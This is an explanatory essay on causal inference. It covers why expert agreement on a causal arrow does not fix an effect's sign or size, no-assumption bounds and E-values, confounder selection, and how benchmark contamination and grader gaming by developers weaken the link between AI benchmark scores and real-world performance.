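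A doctor who insisted before the trial that there was an arrow from the drugs to death would have been right, but prescribing the drugs because of it would have killed patients. People hoped the drugs would help because they believed that the drugs reduce extra beats and that extra beats lead to death. The first belief was true of everyone in the randomised comparison, because the investigators had selected patients whose extra beats the drugs reduced. The second may also be true. But the drugs could also affect death by some other route, and the total effect depends on all the routes. Agreement on every arrow in a chain therefore doesn't establish the sign of the total effect if there is another path outside the chain.

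This trial doesn't refute Ramos, who leaves the sign open. *Preliminary report* describes the benefit of such drugs as unknown beforehand, but the result still went against expectations. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call it "especially surprising" because the patients had only a moderate risk of dying from an arrhythmia. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know at least the sign of its effect, and agreement on the arrow doesn't supply it.

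*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* also recounts a dispute about how doctors came to believe in these drugs. The philosopher Jeremy Howick presents the case as a warning against trusting a plausible mechanism over statistics. Bennett Holman, another philosopher, argues that it was an instance of massive sponsorship bias, so it can't show that one kind of evidence is better than the other. If Holman is right, the case illustrates a problem with any test based on consensus. A poll would not distinguish a hundred specialists who all relied on the same slanted research from a hundred who reached their views independently, even though the first group provides much less evidence.

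Later doctors may have made the opposite mistake by applying the trial's result too widely. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning against flecainide for patients who have had a heart attack and whose hearts pump weakly. It objects that doctors extended the warning to other heart conditions, such as cardiomyopathies and stable coronary disease, without direct evidence. The trial probably makes the arrow plausible for patients with these other conditions, as Ramos would expect, but establishing the size of the effect, and perhaps its sign, would require new evidence for each condition.

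### An arrow that came into doubt

The arrow itself came into doubt in the case of high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol and heart attacks. People with high levels of this "good cholesterol" have fewer heart attacks, and a causal effect was plausible because HDL particles carry cholesterol away from artery walls. Several companies developed drugs to raise it.

In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues published a genetic study, *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*. In ordinary observational data, each standard deviation increase in HDL cholesterol was associated with 38% lower odds of a heart attack. The researchers then studied people with an inherited gene variant that raises HDL cholesterol. Chance largely determines which variant a child inherits from a parent, so carriers should resemble other people in diet, exercise and income. If HDL cholesterol protected the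 heart as much as the observational data suggested, carriers should have had about 13% less risk. Voight and colleagues compared 20,913 people who had had a heart attack with 95,407 who had not, and found almost no difference in risk between carriers and non-carriers (odds ratio 0.99). A score based on 14 variants gave an odds ratio of 0.93 per standard deviation increase in HDL cholesterol, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.26. The same approach did find a clear harmful effect of LDL, or "bad", cholesterol, so the method could detect an effect.

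In the same year, the randomised trial dal-OUTCOMES reported results for the drug dalcetrapib in 15,871 patients who had recently had a heart attack or a similar emergency. HDL cholesterol rose by 31% to 40% in patients on the drug and by 4% to 11% in those on placebo. A heart attack, stroke or another of the trial's outcome events occurred in 8.3% of the dalcetrapib group and 8.0% of the placebo group.

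None of this proves the arrow is wrong. The interval for the genetic score is wide enough to include a useful benefit, and a drug may raise the amount of cholesterol in HDL particles without improving what the particles do. Under the usual definition, an average can almost never refute an arrow, because effects on different people could cancel out. But the evidence makes it likely that most of the original association came from something else, such as confounding by other blood fats or general health.

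Ramos could reply that the link between HDL cholesterol and heart disease was never embarrassingly causal, and it is hard to say how close it came. A reviewer in 2000 would have found consistent data from large studies, a plausible mechanism and many specialists who accepted the arrow. But much of the specialists' confidence came from the association itself. When that happens, researchers use the same confounded data twice, first to justify the arrow and then to estimate the effect. Agreement based on trials or an observed mechanism, as with asbestos and mesothelioma, doesn't have this problem. Ramos mentions both kinds of support, but a reviewer who only asks whether specialists agree won't learn which kind they have.

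### How well do experts and language models judge arrows?

Few studies have measured how often specialists draw the same arrows. *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, a review of methods, found limited information even on how to consult specialists. In a survey by Barnard-Mayers and colleagues, only 20% of the people who used causal graphs at least sometimes built them by a systematic process such as a literature review or expert consensus. The rest relied on informal reading and conversation or reused published graphs.

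*DoWhy* (2021), a paper about a software library for causal analysis, reports that domain experts sometimes confuse correlation with causation and sometimes don't understand the system well enough to describe it. It can also be unclear who counts as an expert. *Reflection on modern methods* draws on a workshop about online medical consultations in England, where patients, health professionals, researchers, commissioners and industry representatives all helped to draw graphs. In a group like this, patients might reject an arrow that practically every doctor accepts.

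We can also infer little about the rest of the graph from agreement on one arrow. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) gives the example of an aid agency that consults two experts about famine. They agree that rainfall affects crop yield but draw different graphs. The paper proposes rules for merging compatible graphs. One expert's account of a variable can include causes that the other's lacks, as long as the accounts match on the variables they share. The merged graph can therefore contain a confounder that only one expert thought of. Merging graphs is a better use of several experts than counting votes for the arrow they agree on, although it can't add a confounder that they all missed.

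Language models can be used as a cheap substitute for a panel, and there is more data on how they perform. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked 12 open-weight models whether one variable directly causes another, for every ordered pair of variables in six published graphs on subjects that included medicine, river ecology and coal processing. They worded the question in five ways, for a total of about 2.5 million queries. The models found many of the arrows in the published graphs but added far too many others. They wrongly reported a direct effect 36.0% of the time when the published arrow ran in the opposite direction, 40.0% when the first variable affected the second only through others, and 28.2% for the remaining pairs.

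An indirect cause is still a cause, so the 40.0% matters less for Ramos's purpose than for reconstructing a graph. But indirect causes account for only about 9% of all the false arrows. In the rest, the first variable has no effect on the second in the published graph, direct or indirect. The models also reported confidence of 80% or more for about four-fifths of the false arrows.

Agreement was a somewhat better guide than stated confidence. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the arrows that a larger model endorsed under at least four of the five wordings, the share that matched the published graphs rose from 25% to 33%, so two-thirds still did not match. The published graphs are an imperfect standard, since each reflects choices by whoever drew it, and Kumar and colleagues had no figures for how far other specialists would have agreed. The models had between 4 and 72 billion parameters,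 which is small for 2026, so stronger ones may do better. The larger models in the study did better than the smaller ones on five of the six graphs, but most of the gains were modest, and there was no gain on the largest graph.

Under the usual reading of a graph, drawing too many arrows is safer than drawing too few. But it makes these models least helpful for deciding which arrows to leave out, the decision researchers find hardest.

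## What can be learned when the arrow is certain but the confounders are unknown?

Much can remain unknown even after everyone accepts the main arrow. Suppose a researcher has records of 200 AI systems that companies put to work. Developers gave 100 of them extra training for their particular task, and 65 of these succeeded, meaning that the company was still using the system a year later. Of the other 100, 40 succeeded. Suppose also that practically everyone in the field agrees that extra training affects success, so the relation is embarrassingly causal.

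The success rates are 65% and 40%, so the naive difference is +25 percentage points. Someone who is sure of the arrow might take this difference for the effect, or at least conclude that the effect is positive.

### The hidden variable

Now suppose that some of the systems came from strong engineering teams and the rest from weak ones, and that nobody recorded which. The full results are:

| Team | Succeeded with extra training | Succeeded without it | Difference |
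|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60 of 80 (75%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | −5 points |
| Weak | 5 of 20 (25%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | −5 points |
| All | 65 of 100 (65%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | +25 points |

The extra training lowered the success rate by 5 points in both groups, perhaps because it made the systems worse at unusual requests. Half of the 200 systems came from strong teams. So, assuming team strength is the only confounder, the adjustment formula gives a success rate of 50% if every system had the training and 55% if none did, an effect of −5 points. The naive difference has the wrong sign because strong teams built 80 of the 100 systems with extra training and only 20 of the 100 without it.

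Pearl, Glymour and Jewell's drug example contained a similar reversal, but its data included each patient's sex. Here the researcher has only the bottom row of the table, which would look the same if developers had chosen the systems for extra training by tossing a coin and the training had raised the success rate by 25 points. So the effect is not identified, and more records of the same kind wouldn't help.

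### Bounds without assumptions about the confounders

The bottom row does rule out some effects. Each system has two potential outcomes, one with the extra training and one without it. As Hernán and Robins explain, nobody ever observes both. Let $m_1$ be the percentage of the 100 untrained systems that would have succeeded with the training, and $m_0$ the percentage of the 100 trained systems that would have succeeded without it. The two groups are the same size, so training all 200 systems would give a success rate halfway between 65 and $m_1$. Training none would give a rate halfway between $m_0$ and 40. The effect in percentage points is the difference:

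$$\frac{65 + m_1}{2} - \frac{m_0 + 40}{2} = \frac{25 + m_1 - m_0}{2}$$

Both unknown percentages must lie between 0 and 100. The effect is lowest, at −37.5 points, if $m_1$ is 0 and $m_0$ is 100. It is highest, at +62.5 points, if $m_1$ is 100 and $m_0$ is 0. Statisticians call these the no-assumption bounds, worst-case bounds or Manski bounds. Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues (2014), in *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects*, report that Robins derived them in 1989 and the economist Charles Manski independently derived them in 1990. The name "no-assumption" isn't quite accurate, because the derivation assumes that training one system doesn't affect another's success and that "extra training" is a single treatment. The bounds also ignore sampling error.

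Counting systems leads to the same result. At worst, the training harmed all 35 systems that had it and failed, and would have harmed all 40 that succeeded without it, which makes 75 of 200, or 37.5%. At best, it helped all 65 that had it and succeeded, and would have helped all 60 that failed without it, which makes 125 of 200, or 62.5%. Every system belongs to exactly one of these two counts, so the bounds for a success-or-failure outcome are always 100 points apart. Before seeing any data, the researcher could say only that the effect was between −100 and +100 points. The data halve that range, but the narrower range always includes zero. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) concludes that data alone cannot reveal even the sign of an average effect.

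Agreement that the training has an effect doesn't narrow the bounds on the average effect. It rules out only the possibility that the training makes no difference to any system. The average effect could still be anywhere from −37.5 to +62.5. It could even be zero, because benefits to some systems could cancel out harms to others. If the experts agreed on the stronger claim that the average effect isn't exactly zero, this would remove only a single point from the interval.

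An assumption about the direction of the effect is more useful. Suppose the experts say that extra training never turns a success into a failure, an assumption known as monotone treatment response. Then the trained systems would have done no better without the training, so $m_0$ is at most 65, and the untrained systems would have done no worse with it, so $m_1$ is at least 40. The lower bound on the effect rises to zero and the upper bound stays at +62.5. *Monotone Treatment Response* (1997) introduced this kind of analysis. The method requires no assumption about how people come to get one treatment or another, so the result holds whatever the confounders are.

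Richardson and colleagues think such an assumption might be plausible for flu vaccination, because there is no evidence that the vaccine makes anyone more likely to catch flu. In the invented example it is false. $m_0$ is really 70 and $m_1$ is 35, and an average effect of −5 points means the training would make at least 10 of the 200 systems fail. The interval from 0 to +62.5 therefore excludes the true effect. The researcher couldn't detect the error from the bottom row, because any four counts of successes and failures are compatible with training that never harms. Doctors who had assumed that encainide and flecainide never cause a death would have made the same mistake.

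The arrow doesn't express the assumption of monotonicity. Imbens writes that this assumption is easy to state with potential outcomes but harder to capture in a graph, and he gives the difficulty of capturing such assumptions as one reason economists have been slow to adopt graphs. A researcher who wants to use monotonicity has to state and defend it separately.

The experts might instead know something about how developers chose systems for training. Suppose they say that the systems with extra training would have done at least as well as the others if all 200 had been treated alike. Under this assumption, called monotone treatment selection, $m_1$ is at most 65 and $m_0$ is at least 40, so the effect is at most +25 points, which is the naive difference. The assumption is true in the example, and the resulting interval, −37.5 to +25, contains the true effect but does not determine whether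 that effect is positive or negative.

Knowledge of this kind can settle the sign of the effect when the selection works against the observed association. Richardson and colleagues use an invented example from Robins in which 1,400 of 2,000 HIV patients chose to take the drug AZT, and 500 patients died in each group. The death rate was 36% with the drug and 83% without it, and the no-assumption bounds run from a reduction of 70 points to an increase of 30. If the patients who took AZT were already sicker, the comparison understates the drug's benefit, so the true reduction must be at least 48 points. In the example of the 200 systems, by contrast, the stronger teams favoured the training, so the naive difference overstates its benefit.

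*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* recommends that researchers report how much each added assumption shrinks the bounds. For the 200 systems, such a report would look like this, with a last column that only the inventor of the example could fill in:

| Assumption | Possible effect, in points | True here? |
|---|---|---|
| None about the effect or the confounders | −37.5 to +62.5 | |
| Training affects at least one system | −37.5 to +62.5 | Yes |
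| Training never harms | 0 to +62.5 | No |
| Trained systems would have done at least as well anyway | −37.5 to +25 | Yes |
| Both of the previous two | 0 to +25 | No |
| No confounding | +25 | No |

*Monotone Confounding, Monotone Treatment Selection and Monotone Treatment Response* (Jiang, Chiba and VanderWeele, 2014) derives bounds for several such combinations. The combination in the table gives a fairly narrow interval that many readers would find convincing, but the interval is wrong because one of the two assumptions is false.

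Learning about team strength wouldn't narrow the no-assumption bounds either. They run from −36 to +64 for strong teams and from −39 to +61 for weak teams, and averaging the two gives −37.5 to +62.5 again. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) notes that the bounds have a width of exactly one, or 100 points, at every value of the recorded variables. The adjusted estimate of −5 also depends on there being no other confounder after adjusting for team strength. The example was built so that this is true, but a real researcher would have to argue for it.

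### How strong would a confounder have to be?

The no-assumption bounds allow for confounders of any strength, including absurd ones. Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, describe a confounder $U$ by two ratios. The first, $RR_{EU}$, is the largest number of times by which any category of the confounder is more common among exposed cases than among unexposed ones. The second, $RR_{UD}$, compares outcome rates between categories of the confounder among cases with the same exposure, and is again the largest such ratio. Together they give a bounding factor:

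$$BF = \frac{RR_{EU} \times RR_{UD}}{RR_{EU} + RR_{UD} - 1}$$

If the observed risk ratio is above one, the true ratio must be at least the observed ratio divided by $BF$. In the example, the observed ratio is 65% / 40%, or 1.625. Strong teams built 80% of the trained systems and 20% of the others, so the first ratio is 4. Systems from strong teams succeeded 3 times as often as systems from weak ones with the training (75% against 25%) and about 2.7 times as often without it. The second ratio is the larger of these, 3. The bounding factor is therefore 4 × 3 / 6 = 2, and the true risk ratio must be at least 1.625 / 2, or about 0.81.

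Since 2 is larger than 1.625, a confounder this strong could explain the whole association and even reverse it. The bounding factor is the largest bias that a confounder with these two ratios can produce, so it doesn't show that this happened. The true risk ratio is 50% divided by 55%, or 0.91. Ding and VanderWeele's version for differences puts the effect at −11.25 points or higher, and the true effect is −5.

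A researcher who has never heard of team strength can't calculate its bounding factor, but can work out what would be needed to explain the association away. If the two ratios are equal, each must be at least

$$RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

where $RR$ is the observed risk ratio. Ding and VanderWeele later named this quantity the E-value. Here it is 1.625 + √(1.625 × 0.625), or about 2.63. The two ratios needn't be equal. A confounder twice as common among the trained systems would have to multiply the success rate by at least 4.3, and one four times as common would have to multiply it by about 2.05. Team strength, with ratios of 4 and 3, is more than strong enough.

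Once sampling error is taken into account, a weaker confounder could be enough to make the data compatible with no effect. With only 200 systems, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio starts at about 1.23, and a confounder whose two ratios are both about 1.76 could lower that limit to one. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* advises researchers to report this figure as well as the one for the point estimate.

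The method is most persuasive for very large associations. In a historical study by Hammond and Horn, smokers got lung cancer 10.73 times as often as non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a shared genetic cause might explain this. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that a two-category confounder could do so only if it were at least 10.73 times as common in smokers and made lung cancer at least 10.73 times as likely. Ding and VanderWeele show that two ratios of 10.73 would still not be enough, because the bounding factor would be 5.63 and would leave a risk ratio of at least 1.91. Two equal ratios would have to reach 20.95. It is hard to imagine a gene that is 21 times as common in smokers and makes lung cancer 21 times as likely, so readers can reject Fisher's explanation without examining every gene.

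None of these formulas includes a term for how many experts accept the arrow, so the E-value would be 2.63 whether they were unanimous or evenly split.

### Guessing the strength of something nobody has thought of

If team strength is known but unmeasured, experts can estimate how much it matters. Richardson and colleagues give a formula for a confounder with two categories that affects the outcome equally with and without the exposure, as team strength does here. The bias is the confounder's effect on the success rate multiplied by the difference in how common it is between the two groups. Being on a strong team adds 50 points to the success rate, and the share of strong teams differs by 60 points, so the bias is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, or 30 points. Subtracting this from the naive +25 gives exactly −5. If the experts had guessed 40 points instead of 50, they would have put the bias at 24 points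 and the effect at +1. The answer is sensitive to the guess, but the experts know which quantity they are guessing and could check it against other projects.

If nobody has thought of team strength, there is no guess to check. Richardson and colleagues accept that this kind of analysis suits confounders that researchers know about but couldn't measure, and that it may not apply when no particular confounder is known. The obvious objection to sensitivity analysis is therefore that it requires analysts to specify the strength of an unknown confounder. *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* likewise describes Ding and VanderWeele's method as requiring the analyst to guess how strongly the confounder is associated with the exposure and the outcome.

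Ding and VanderWeele say that whether an analyst has to guess the two ratios depends on the conclusion being drawn. The analyst can say without guessing that confounding can't explain the association unless the ratios satisfy a certain inequality. This holds for any number of confounders taken together, including ones nobody has thought of. But Ding and VanderWeele acknowledge that an analyst who specifies the ratios and works out what effect remains is making an assumption.

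This answers the objection to the calculation, but most people calculate an E-value to find out whether the effect is real. To conclude from an E-value of 2.63 that the training probably works, the researcher still has to guess that confounding of that strength is unlikely. With a risk ratio of 1.625, the conclusion depends on that guess, whereas almost any reasonable guess leads to the same conclusion about smoking.

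An analyst who makes no guesses about the confounders is left with the no-assumption bounds. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) presents a version of the bounding factor, due to the statistician Arvid Sjölander, that uses only the observed data. For the 200 systems, it puts the true risk ratio between 0.46 and 4.13, which are the ratios of the earlier worst-case success rates (32.5% to 70%, and 82.5% to 20%).

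The guess can at least be about something more familiar than an unnamed variable. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a sensitivity analysis that uses average potential outcomes and doesn't require a description of the confounder. In the example, the researcher can ask experts how much better the trained systems would have done than the others if both groups had been treated alike, and the experts can answer from a general impression that better-run projects get more training. The effect is the naive +25 points minus this gap, so it is positive only if the gap is smaller than 25 points. The true gap is 30 points (70% against 40% if neither group had the training, and 65% against 35% if both did). An expert could suspect a gap that large without being able to say what caused it, but the researcher can't check that judgement against the data.

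*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* also recommends naming specific confounders that might be missing, and comparing the E-value with how strongly measured variables are associated with the outcome. This is good advice for confounders that are known but unmeasured, but it works for unknown ones only if they are no stronger than the variables people thought to measure. Suppose the strongest measured variable is task difficulty, with two ratios of 1.8. The researcher would reasonably think that a confounder was unlikely to reach 2.63, yet team strength would still have reversed the result. A small E-value is therefore a good reason for doubt, but a moderately large one is little reason to rule out a confounder that nobody has considered.

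### Choosing what to adjust for

Researchers usually have data on some other variables, such as task difficulty, model size and budget. They can use the backdoor condition to decide which to adjust for, but only if they know the whole graph. In *Principles of confounder selection*, VanderWeele (2019) recommends the disjunctive cause criterion, which requires less knowledge. Researchers using it adjust for every measured variable that comes before the exposure and causes the exposure, the outcome or both.

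The simpler rule of adjusting for everything measured before the exposure can go wrong. Suppose a company picks systems for its demonstration day if their managers are enthusiastic or their tasks are easy. Enthusiastic managers also order more training, and easy tasks lead to more success. Being picked is then a collider, and adjusting for it creates an association between training and success even if there was none. The disjunctive criterion leaves out being picked because it causes neither training nor success.

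The other simple rule is to adjust only for common causes of the exposure and the outcome. Suppose strong teams test their systems more thoroughly before anyone decides about extra training, and team strength affects success only through this testing. Suppose also that the amount of testing does not influence the decision. Testing is then not a common cause, so this rule leaves it out. The disjunctive criterion includes testing because it affects success, and adjusting for it removes all the confounding by team strength. The criterion can therefore handle an unknown confounder if every path through that confounder also passes through something the researcher has measured and adjusted for.

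VanderWeele makes two exceptions. Researchers should leave out any variable known to affect the outcome only through the exposure, such as a lottery that gives some developers free computing time for extra training. Adjusting for the lottery would often worsen the bias from team strength. Researchers should also include good proxies for an unmeasured common cause. A team's past record might serve as a proxy for its strength, and adjusting for it would usually reduce the bias. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* (Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues, 2025) recommends this modified rule, followed by a sensitivity analysis for any remaining confounding.

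The criterion guarantees that if any set of the measured variables is enough to remove the confounding, the set it selects is enough too. The proof also assumes faithfulness. Guo, Lundborg and Zhao (2022) point out in *Confounder Selection* that the existence of such a set is the weakest condition under which adjustment could work, since without it no choice of measured variables succeeds. When the condition fails, adjusting for the selected set can leave more bias than adjusting for everything measured before the exposure. If the records of the 200 systems contain only variables unrelated to team strength, the researcher can follow the criterion perfectly and still get an estimate close to +25.

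Guo and colleagues also stress that observational data alone can't show whether the condition holds. Randomised experiments and some other designs avoid the need for this condition. Otherwise, a researcher has to rely on knowledge of the field, and agreement among experts is more useful here than it is for the main arrow. To apply the criterion, the researcher must judge whether each recorded variable affects the exposure and whether it affects the outcome, and these judgements determine the estimate. For example, if experts agree that testing improves success, the researcher has a reason to adjust for testing, which changes the result from +25 to −5 in that version of the example.

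## Which arrows in a graph of AI evaluation would pass the test?

Buyers of AI models would most like to draw an arrow from a model's benchmark score to its results at work. That arrow fails Ramos's test, although most of the arrows around it pass. The graph below covers one model and one company that might use it to answer customers' letters.

### Building the graph

Capability ($K$), which nobody can observe directly, and contamination ($Z$) come before the score ($B$). The company sees the score and then makes the decision $S$, whether to deploy the model. The outcome ($Y$) is the share of letters the company answers correctly over the following year, whether or not it uses this model. $U$ stands for common causes, such as the developer's money, data and skill, and any that nobody has thought of.

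The graph covers one version of the model. If this year's complaints lead the developer to retrain it, the retrained model needs its own variables, because a causal graph can't contain loops.

Nobody has polled the field about these arrows, so the verdicts here are judgements:

| Arrow | Would practically everyone accept it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| K → B | Yes | A model that can do the tasks gets more of them right |
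| Z → B | Yes | A model can repeat answers it has memorised |
| K → Y | Yes, if the job uses the ability tested | A more able model makes fewer mistakes in letters |
| B → S | Yes | Buyers look at scores |
| S → Y | Yes | A model can't answer letters until somebody deploys it |
| U → K and U → Y | Yes | Money and skill pay for better training, and for better support after the sale |
| U → Z | Probably | Some developers filter their training data more carefully than others |
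| Z → Y | No | Memorised answers may or may not be of any use in real letters |
| B → Y, other than through S | No | The number does nothing to a letter |

The arrow from contamination to score has the best experimental support. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created leaks deliberately, because questions that have already leaked may differ from others in difficulty, format or popularity, which could also affect scores. Each of 2,048 families of programming tasks offered four possible values, and only a private list showed which was correct. For each model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a model, each on the list entries for a different half of the tasks. Singh could then compare results on the same task with and without the leak. Accuracy was between 3 and 11 percentage points higher with the leak in all four combinations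 of model and language. Ability can't explain the difference, because even a very capable model could only guess without the list.

The evidence for the arrow from score to deployment is less formal. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) write in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* that scores now influence procurement, investment and governance. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) write in *Benchmark Contamination* that models are deployed on the basis of claims about performance, speed and cost. Neither paper measures how often a score changes a buyer's decision, but the arrow is correct if this happens even once. A high score could speed up or delay deployment. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, quoted by Ryan Othniel Kearns in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, names benchmarks among the tools for judging whether a general-purpose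 model poses systemic risk. Models in that category have extra legal duties, so a very high score might sometimes delay a release.

Deciding which model to deploy is like picking a card in Ramos's booster draft. A card can help win games only if it's in the deck, and the company's letters obviously depend on which model answers them. The benchmark score is like the card's win rate on 17Lands. That number affects drafters' results by changing what they pick, but no drafter thinks that editing it would make the card stronger. The kind of agreement Ramos describes therefore supports an arrow from the choice of model to the outcome, but supports one from the score to the outcome only through that choice.

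### Three ways to raise a score

Suppose a model scores 78% and its developer wants it to score 85%. The developer can change the reported score, train the model on the answers, or improve the model.

Altering the number might mean editing a results table or interfering with the program that marks the answers. Angulo and colleagues call interference with the marking "grader gaming" and keep it separate from contamination, because it doesn't change what the model knows about the answers. Of the three methods, this one is closest to the formal operation $do(B=85)$, because the score no longer depends on capability or contamination and the model itself is unchanged. If the company has already chosen its model, the new number won't change any of the letters. If it hasn't, it may choose this model over a better one because of the new number, and raising the score would then make the outcome worse.

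Training on the answers sets $Z$ instead, and improving the model sets $K$. Suppose the published score is 85% after any of the three changes, and the company is already using the model, which gets 70% of letters right. The model still gets 70% right after the developer alters the number, and also after training on the answers if customers never ask the benchmark's questions. After a real improvement, it might get 75% right.

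Epidemiologists call this the problem of multiple versions of a treatment. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* gives the assumption that rules it out: an exposure must have the same effect on an individual no matter how the individual came to be exposed. If $Y(b)$ is the outcome that would follow from a score of $b$, the assumption is that

$$Y = Y(b) \quad \text{whenever } B = b$$

This requires a single value of $Y(85)$, but the example has two, 70% and 75%. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* warns that without this assumption, researchers are comparing different treatments under the same label.

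Some medical measurements have the same difficulty. *Longitudinal causal effect of modified creatinine index on all-cause mortality* studies patients with kidney failure, using an index based on creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Patients can change their index by eating more protein, exercising or having inflammation treated, and these may affect survival differently. The paper therefore advises caution in treating the link between the index and death as causal. It still recommends the index as a simple way to monitor patients and decide who needs further tests. A benchmark score could be useful to a buyer in the same way.

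VanderWeele and Hernán show that researchers can still define effects when a treatment has several versions. They can study each version separately, or specify how common each version is and calculate the effect of that mixture. Suppose half of all seven-point gains come from leaked answers and half from real improvements. A seven-point gain then brings an average of 2.5 more correct answers per hundred letters. If nine-tenths of the gains come from leaked answers, the average falls to 0.5. "The effect of the score" would therefore depend mostly on how developers were raising scores that year. Their methods could change quickly once buyers start paying for high scores, and Song and colleagues suggest that competition on leaderboards already gives developers an incentive to train for the test.

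### A score as a surrogate endpoint

Doctors have long used surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the result they care about. For example, researchers can see a tumour shrink long before they know whether a cancer drug has prolonged life. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes three graphs. In the first, which is the ideal case, the treatment affects survival only by changing the surrogate. In the second, the treatment also affects survival by another route. In the third, the treatment affects the surrogate and survival separately, and the surrogate has no effect on survival.

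If the treatment is a change in how a developer trains a model, and the surrogate is the model's score, the first two graphs are wrong, because once a company has chosen its model, the score doesn't affect how well letters are answered. The third graph is closer, but it leaves out capability, which affects both the score and the quality of the letters. Training that makes the model more capable raises both, so the score can be informative about the letters without affecting them. Training on the benchmark's answers raises only the score, and an evaluator can't tell from the score alone which kind of training took place.

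A surrogate can also be misleading about the sign of an effect. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the term "surrogate paradox" for cases like the arrhythmia drugs, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes and yet makes the outcome worse. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* reports three questions that VanderWeele proposed for judging this risk, and all three apply to benchmark scores:

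- Might the treatment harm the outcome by a route that doesn't involve the surrogate? Training on thousands of multiple-choice questions could make a model's letters curt.
- Might confounding explain why better surrogate values go with better outcomes? Rich developers may have both higher scores and better customer support.
- Might the treatment change the surrogate in different cases from those in which the surrogate matters? Extra training might raise the scores of weak models only, while differences in score might matter only among strong ones.

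If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", a buyer can have more confidence in the score. Each answer is a judgement about a particular benchmark and a particular job, so a buyer can't infer it from universal agreement that capable models score well.

### Does contamination confound scores and outcomes?

Contamination is a popular explanation for models that score well and then disappoint. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026), for example, lists it among the possible reasons why deployments in industry fail despite success on benchmarks. A confounder has to affect both the score and the outcome. Contamination may affect only the score, which would make it a source of measurement error. Capability fits the definition of a confounder better because it affects both, and this is largely why the association between score and outcome is useful to buyers.

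Song and colleagues treat a model's score as the sum of two parts:

$$s_B = s_0 + \Delta$$

Here $s_B$ is the model's benchmark score, $s_0$ is the score it would get if contamination were excluded as far as possible, and $\Delta$ is the gap between them. Whether $\Delta$ is measurement error or a sign of confounding depends on what else in the graph is connected to it.

Suppose there are four equally common kinds of model. Their clean scores are 60 or 80, and a leak adds either nothing or 20 points. The last two columns show the percentage of letters they get right in two different worlds:

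| Clean score | Added by leak | Reported score | Letters right, world 1 | Letters right, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 80 | 0 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| 60 | 20 | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 100 | 90 | 70 |

In world 1, leaks happen by chance and affect only the score. Models with a reported score of 60 get 70% of letters right. Those with 80 average 80%, because half of them are weak models with a leak, and those with 100 get 90%. Each extra point of reported score is therefore associated with half a percentage point more letters right, compared with a full percentage point for each extra point of clean score. The leaks weaken the association without reversing it, as random measurement error normally does.

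In world 2, leaks come from careless developers, who don't check their training data for benchmark questions or test their models' updates properly. Their faulty updates spoil 20 letters in a hundred. Carelessness is a confounder because it raises the score through the leak and lowers the quality of the letters through the updates. Models with reported scores of 60, 80 and 100 now all average 70% of letters right, so the buyer can't use the score to choose between them. If the faulty updates spoiled more than 20 letters in a hundred, models with higher scores would get fewer letters right on average.

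The usual correction for measurement error works only in world 1. It divides the observed slope by the reliability of the measurement, which is the share of the variance in reported scores that comes from clean scores. That share is one half in both worlds, so the correction raises the slope in world 1 from half a point to the correct one point, but leaves the slope in world 2 at zero.

An analyst who knew which models had leaks could solve the problem in both worlds by comparing models with leaks only with each other, and clean models only with each other. Each extra point of score would then go with one more letter right in every hundred. But leaderboards usually publish just the model and its score, as Angulo and colleagues point out, and when developers keep the details private, it is often unknown whether a model is contaminated. Testing every model on fresh questions would also restore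 this slope. In world 2, though, a careless developer's model would still get 20 fewer letters right in every hundred than a careful developer's model with the same fresh score.

A third possibility is that the leaked material itself affects the outcome. Angulo and colleagues use "contamination" to cover more than a benchmark's own questions and answers, and one of their five types involves the source documents for the questions. Their example is a private test in clinical genomics based on published case reports. A model trained on those reports can recall the link between a gene and a disease instead of working it out. This inflates the score if the test is meant to measure reasoning, but the same memory could help a doctor whose patient has a mutation described in the reports. In another of their types, which is close to training on the test task, the questions are new but their pattern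 is so familiar that the model answers without the intended reasoning. Such models often fail when the names or numbers in a problem change, so they might do well with routine letters and badly with unusual ones.

The arrow from contamination to outcome is therefore far from embarrassingly causal, and specialists could reasonably disagree about whether the effect is positive or negative. The graph should still include it, because leaving it out would mean assuming that nothing a model learned from leaked material ever affects its work.

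### Can capability be a variable at all?

Two of the arrows that seem safest run from capability to the benchmark score and from capability to how well a model answers letters, but how safe they are depends on what "capability" means. If it means whatever makes a model do well on the benchmark, the arrow to the score is true by definition, but the arrow to the letters needs evidence. The reverse is true if it means whatever makes a model good at answering letters. Buyers need a single ability to affect both. Specialists could accept both arrows while thinking of a different ability for each, and their agreement then wouldn't show whether the benchmark predicts good letters.

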